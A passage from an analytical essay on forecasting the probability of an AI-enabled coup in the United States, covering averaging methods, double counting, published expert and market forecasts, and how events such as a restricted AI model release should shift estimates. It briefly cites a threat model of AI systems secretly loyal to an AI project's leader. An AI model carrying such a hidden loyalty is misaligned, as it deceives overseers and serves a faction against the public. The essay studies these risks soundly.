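The earlier examples differ mostly in their factual assumptions. With a 30% chance of a break and a later hazard of 0.05, the break model gave 3.7%, which is equivalent to a multiplier of 11. The two 40% steps that Davidson suggested on AXRP give 16%, which is equivalent to a multiplier of 50 on a baseline of 0.0007. Someone who prefers 16% to 1.7% therefore believes AI raises the danger ten times as much, whichever model they use. Most of that difference has to come from attempts that nobody makes today.

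### Averaging over uncertain inputs

Suppose a forecaster considers multipliers of 1, 5 and 25 equally likely. Their ordinary average is 10.3. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 5. With the baseline at 0.0007 and a five-year window, there are three ways to turn them into one probability:

| Method | Five-year probability |
|---|---|
| Use the middle multiplier, 5 | 1.7% |
| Use the average multiplier, 10.3 | 3.6% |
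| Calculate all three probabilities and average them | 3.5% |

The last method, averaging the probabilities, is correct if the forecaster gives each multiplier a one-in-three chance. An event's probability is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. Using the average multiplier is a good approximation when hazards are low, but with a baseline of 0.006 it gives 27% instead of 23%. The middle multiplier gives the risk in a typical case, which here is half the correct probability.

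The highest values strongly affect the average. If all 27 results in the table are equally likely, the average is 10.5%, six times the central case. The three results that combine the highest baseline with the highest multiplier account for 59% of that average. Dropping the Freedom House baseline cuts the average to 3.3%. Equal weighting is itself a strong assumption, and a forecaster who finds the 78% result implausible should give it less weight than the 1.7% result.

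The same rule applies to models. Suppose someone gives 50% weight to the multiplier model's 1.7%, 30% to the break model's 3.7% and 20% to the single-opportunity model's 16%. The weighted average is 5.2%, and more than half of it comes from the single-opportunity model, which has the smallest weight. A geometric average with the same weights is 3.4%.

The choice of average can matter in related work too. *AI amplified democratic backsliding an exploration* scores countries on an index, from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China. The ranking was almost always robust to changes in the weights and in how missing data were filled in, but not to replacing the ordinary average with a geometric one. Unlike an index, a probability has a single correct average if the weights are the chances that each model is right.

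Agreement among the three models should add little confidence, because they share inputs. The multiplier and break models both start from Treisman's baseline, and all three depend on the same argument about AI replacing people.

### Signs of double counting and false precision

A forecaster can count AI's effect twice by applying a multiplier to a hazard that already includes it. In the break example, applying a multiplier of 5 to the later hazard of 0.05 would give 0.25 a year and raise the five-year result from 3.7% to about 13%. The forecaster can check for this error by setting the multiplier to 1 and the chance of a break to zero. The result should return to 0.35%, the risk without AI. If it stays higher, another input still includes some of AI's effect. The forecaster should also restore the two inputs one at a time and check whether each represents a different effect.

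A forecaster who splits AI's effect into parts may also double-count it. Forethought argues that three new dynamics significantly increase coup risk, including AI systems openly loyal to a leader and systems secretly loyal to the head of an AI project. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of the three would triple the hazard on its own. Multiplying the effects raises the hazard 27-fold and gives a five-year risk of 9%. But if the three are alternative routes to power, each adds twice the baseline, so the total multiplier is 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 and the risk is 2.4%. Multiplication is right only if the effects reinforce each other, as when one causes more attempts and another makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and even then the resulting success rate can't exceed 100%.

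Reporting the estimate to two decimal places would be false precision. The formula gives 1.73% in the central case, but 1.00% with Polity's baseline instead of V-Dem's. Neither record is clearly better, so the baseline supports nothing more precise than "about 2%" or "1% to 2%". Treisman similarly writes that the exact American hazards "should not be taken too seriously", because they change slightly with the model. A range can also be falsely precise. Varying only the window gives 1.0% to 3.4%, which is too narrow because it treats the multiplier as known.

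### Published estimates

Few published estimates concern the same event. 80,000 Hours calls some mechanisms that could concentrate power "decently likely" and considers the overall probability high enough to be very concerning, but these descriptions could fit 2% or 20%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, covers catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. Its "power centralization" category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert's answer could mostly reflect concern about inequality.

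Three other sources give more comparable numbers. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) surveyed 568 political scientists in July about what kind of political system the United States would have in 2032. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of AI experts in May and June about large democracies becoming authoritarian. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks* (2025) collected figures from forecasting platforms on 8 October 2025. The table also includes Davidson's guess.

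| Who | Event | Place | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup | United States | 30 years from 2025 | 10% |
| Political scientists | Leaders cannot be voted out and face no real checks | United States | In 2032 | 8% |
| Political scientists | Unfair elections and weak checks | United States | In 2032 | 27% |
| Metaculus forecasters | No longer a democracy | United States | By 2030 | 25% |
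| Metaculus forecasters | Trump in power beyond 2028 | United States | After 2028 | 3% |
| AI experts | At least two more become authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | Eight large democracies | By 2040 | About 25% |
| AI experts | At least three more become authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | Eight large democracies | By 2040 | 5% |

The political scientists' 8% forecast is for the event most similar to a seizure of power, though the question did not mention AI. Over the roughly six years to 2032, it corresponds to 1.4% a year, about 20 times the baseline of 0.07%. Part of the gap may arise because the 8% is a mean, which a minority of high answers can raise. If four-fifths of the experts said 2% and the rest said 32%, the mean would be 8%. The experts may also be too pessimistic, since Bright Line Watch adjusts some of their other forecasts for a "record of excess pessimism".

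The 27% is a poor measure of future breakdown because 41% of the same experts think the United States already has unfair elections and weak checks. For those experts, having such a system in 2032 would not be a change.

Metaculus's 25% also seems to include events milder than a seizure of power. Metaculus forecasters gave a 3% chance that Trump would be in power beyond 2028, so most of the 25% must come from erosion that doesn't keep him in office, or from a later leader.

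In markets that use money, traders also have little reason to correct a price of 5% on a rare event, even if its true probability is 1%, unless the market pays interest on their stake. A trader who is sure the event won't happen can pay 95 cents for a bet that returns a dollar in four years, but the same 95 cents would grow to $1.11 at 4% interest. A former top trader on Manifold, a play-money platform, added in the discussion of those forecasts that many of its questions depend on subjective judgements by the person who wrote them. Traders on Manifold gave a 48% chance that Trump's second term would be "the end of Democracy as we know it", a phrase that people could interpret in many ways.

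The AI experts' answers need converting to compare them with a forecast for one country. If the eight democracies had equal and independent risks, the experts' 25% chance of at least two failures would imply a risk of about 12% each. The chance of at least three failures would then be 6%, close to the experts' 5%. But the risks are unlikely to be equal, since V-Dem already counts India as an autocracy. If India's risk were an illustrative 40%, the other seven countries would have a risk of about 8% each. On the central inputs, a five-year window and nine ordinary years give the United States a risk of 2.4% by 2040, so the experts' implied risk still appears to be about three times as high. Their event is also more severe, because "authoritarian" is the lowest of the four categories in the question's index.

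The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that the experts' estimate of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe is about five times higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. That does not support the multiplier of 5, because the catastrophe is the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and the comparison is between two speeds of AI progress, not between a world with AI and one without it.

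All the numerical estimates suggest that 1.7% is on the low side. Political scientists can consider a particular president's actions, which Treisman's model leaves out. Even if their 8% estimate is four times too high, the corrected figure of 2% implies an annual rate of 0.34%, near the top of the recommended baseline range. With a multiplier of 5, that rate would give 8% over a five-year window. But some of the political scientists may already have had AI in mind, in which case applying the full multiplier would count AI's effect twice.

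### What a reported estimate should state

A reader cannot use "a 2% risk of an AI coup" without knowing what would count as one, where, and by when. The estimate should also say whether it assumes that the window opens, what the risk would be without AI, and which routes to power it leaves out. The baseline needs a source, and the multiplier needs a reason. For the central case, an adequate report could be as short as this:

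Over five years in which AI can replace most American soldiers or officials, the United States has about a 2% chance of falling below V-Dem's threshold for electoral democracy. Without AI the chance would be about 0.4%. The 2% comes from multiplying Treisman's rate of 0.07% a year by 5 to account for AI, then accumulating it over the five years. The multiplier is a judgement based on past coups and a simple model of participation, and multipliers from 1 to 25 give 0.4% to 8%. The estimate excludes takeovers by AI companies and includes temporary breakdowns.

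With this information, someone who prefers a multiplier of 10 can recalculate the estimate, and someone who cares about lasting dictatorship can see that 2% is too high an estimate of that outcome. A forecaster who averages several models should also give each model's result and weight, because an average of 5.2% could come from three similar results or from one very high one.

### Which observations should change it

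In 2026 the limited release of a new AI model prompted a debate about how far one event should move such an estimate. Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, too dangerous for public release. It gave access only to its own staff, some customers and a group of partners, including Apple and Google, that would use the model to strengthen their defences. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters predicting government restrictions on AI read the decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others drew a similar conclusion about coups, arguing that such a model lets a smaller group cause serious disruption.

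The size of the update depends on how surprising the model was. By Bayes' rule, evidence can raise a probability to at most its earlier value divided by the probability the forecaster had given to seeing that evidence. Suppose a forecaster put the probability of a break at 30% and thought it 80% likely that a model like Mythos would appear in 2026. The model's arrival could then raise the probability of a break to at most 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%. In the earlier break example, the five-year risk would rise from 3.7% to at most 4.6%. A forecaster who had thought such a model only 40% likely could go as high as 75%, but only if they believed the model was certain to appear if a break was coming.

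The forecaster must also decide which input the evidence affects. Mythos does not replace soldiers or officials, so it does not open the window. It may bring the expected opening date forward, or justify a higher multiplier if small groups could disable the defences of an automated army. Raising the multiplier from 5 to 6 would increase the central estimate from 1.7% to 2.1%. Raising the baseline as well, because the news is alarming, would count Mythos twice.

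Anthropic's response is evidence in both directions, because giving defenders early access makes attacks less likely to succeed but also leaves a private company to decide who can protect themselves. If exclusive access is the main concern, how long it lasts matters more than the first announcement. Access can also narrow after a release. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models Anthropic had already released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

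Signs that American commanders were taking sides in politics should also raise the baseline, well before any attempt. Treisman re-examined a study of Latin America which found that democracies were more likely to fail when powerful groups opposed democracy. The result depended on Argentina and Uruguay, where radical militaries favoured dictatorship. He considered Western military leaders committed to democracy and wrote that a change in this would be a reason to worry. One participant in the discussion of the platform forecasts already saw the dismissal of senior officers and military lawyers as weakening such safeguards.

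Polls showing less support for democracy are weaker evidence. Treisman found no link between public support and later democratic decline in liberal democracies, but he did find one in electoral democracies, which is how V-Dem now classifies the United States. That link varied widely between countries, so a poll might justify a small increase in the estimate but not a doubling.

A further fall in V-Dem's ratings would matter more. In Treisman's model, a drop of 0.1 in America's electoral democracy score would raise the central estimate from 1.7% to about 6%. American Values' *US Democracy Is Backsliding, 3 Separate Reports Say* notes that V-Dem's full scale has two "grey zones" between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy, so a decline could show up in the ratings before a breakdown. Bright Line Watch's experts rate American democracy at 60 out of 100 today. They expect a rating of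 49 in 2032 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins in 2028, 67 if another Republican wins and 72 if a Democrat does.

Forecasters can also agree in advance on what would change their minds. One of Manifold's top forecasters said they would go above 5% for an authoritarian takeover or coup only if the government openly disobeyed the Supreme Court, or at the very least abolished the filibuster. *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* tracks 39 observable events, such as courts blocking the certification of an election because of fraud claims, and averages their probabilities. Bright Line Watch counts 11 of the 37 events tracked for 2025 and 2026 as having occurred. To learn anything from that count, a forecaster needs to estimate how much more often each event happens in democracies that are about to fail than in those that survive. Mass pardons for a president's associates, for example, may be a much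 weaker sign than a blocked election.
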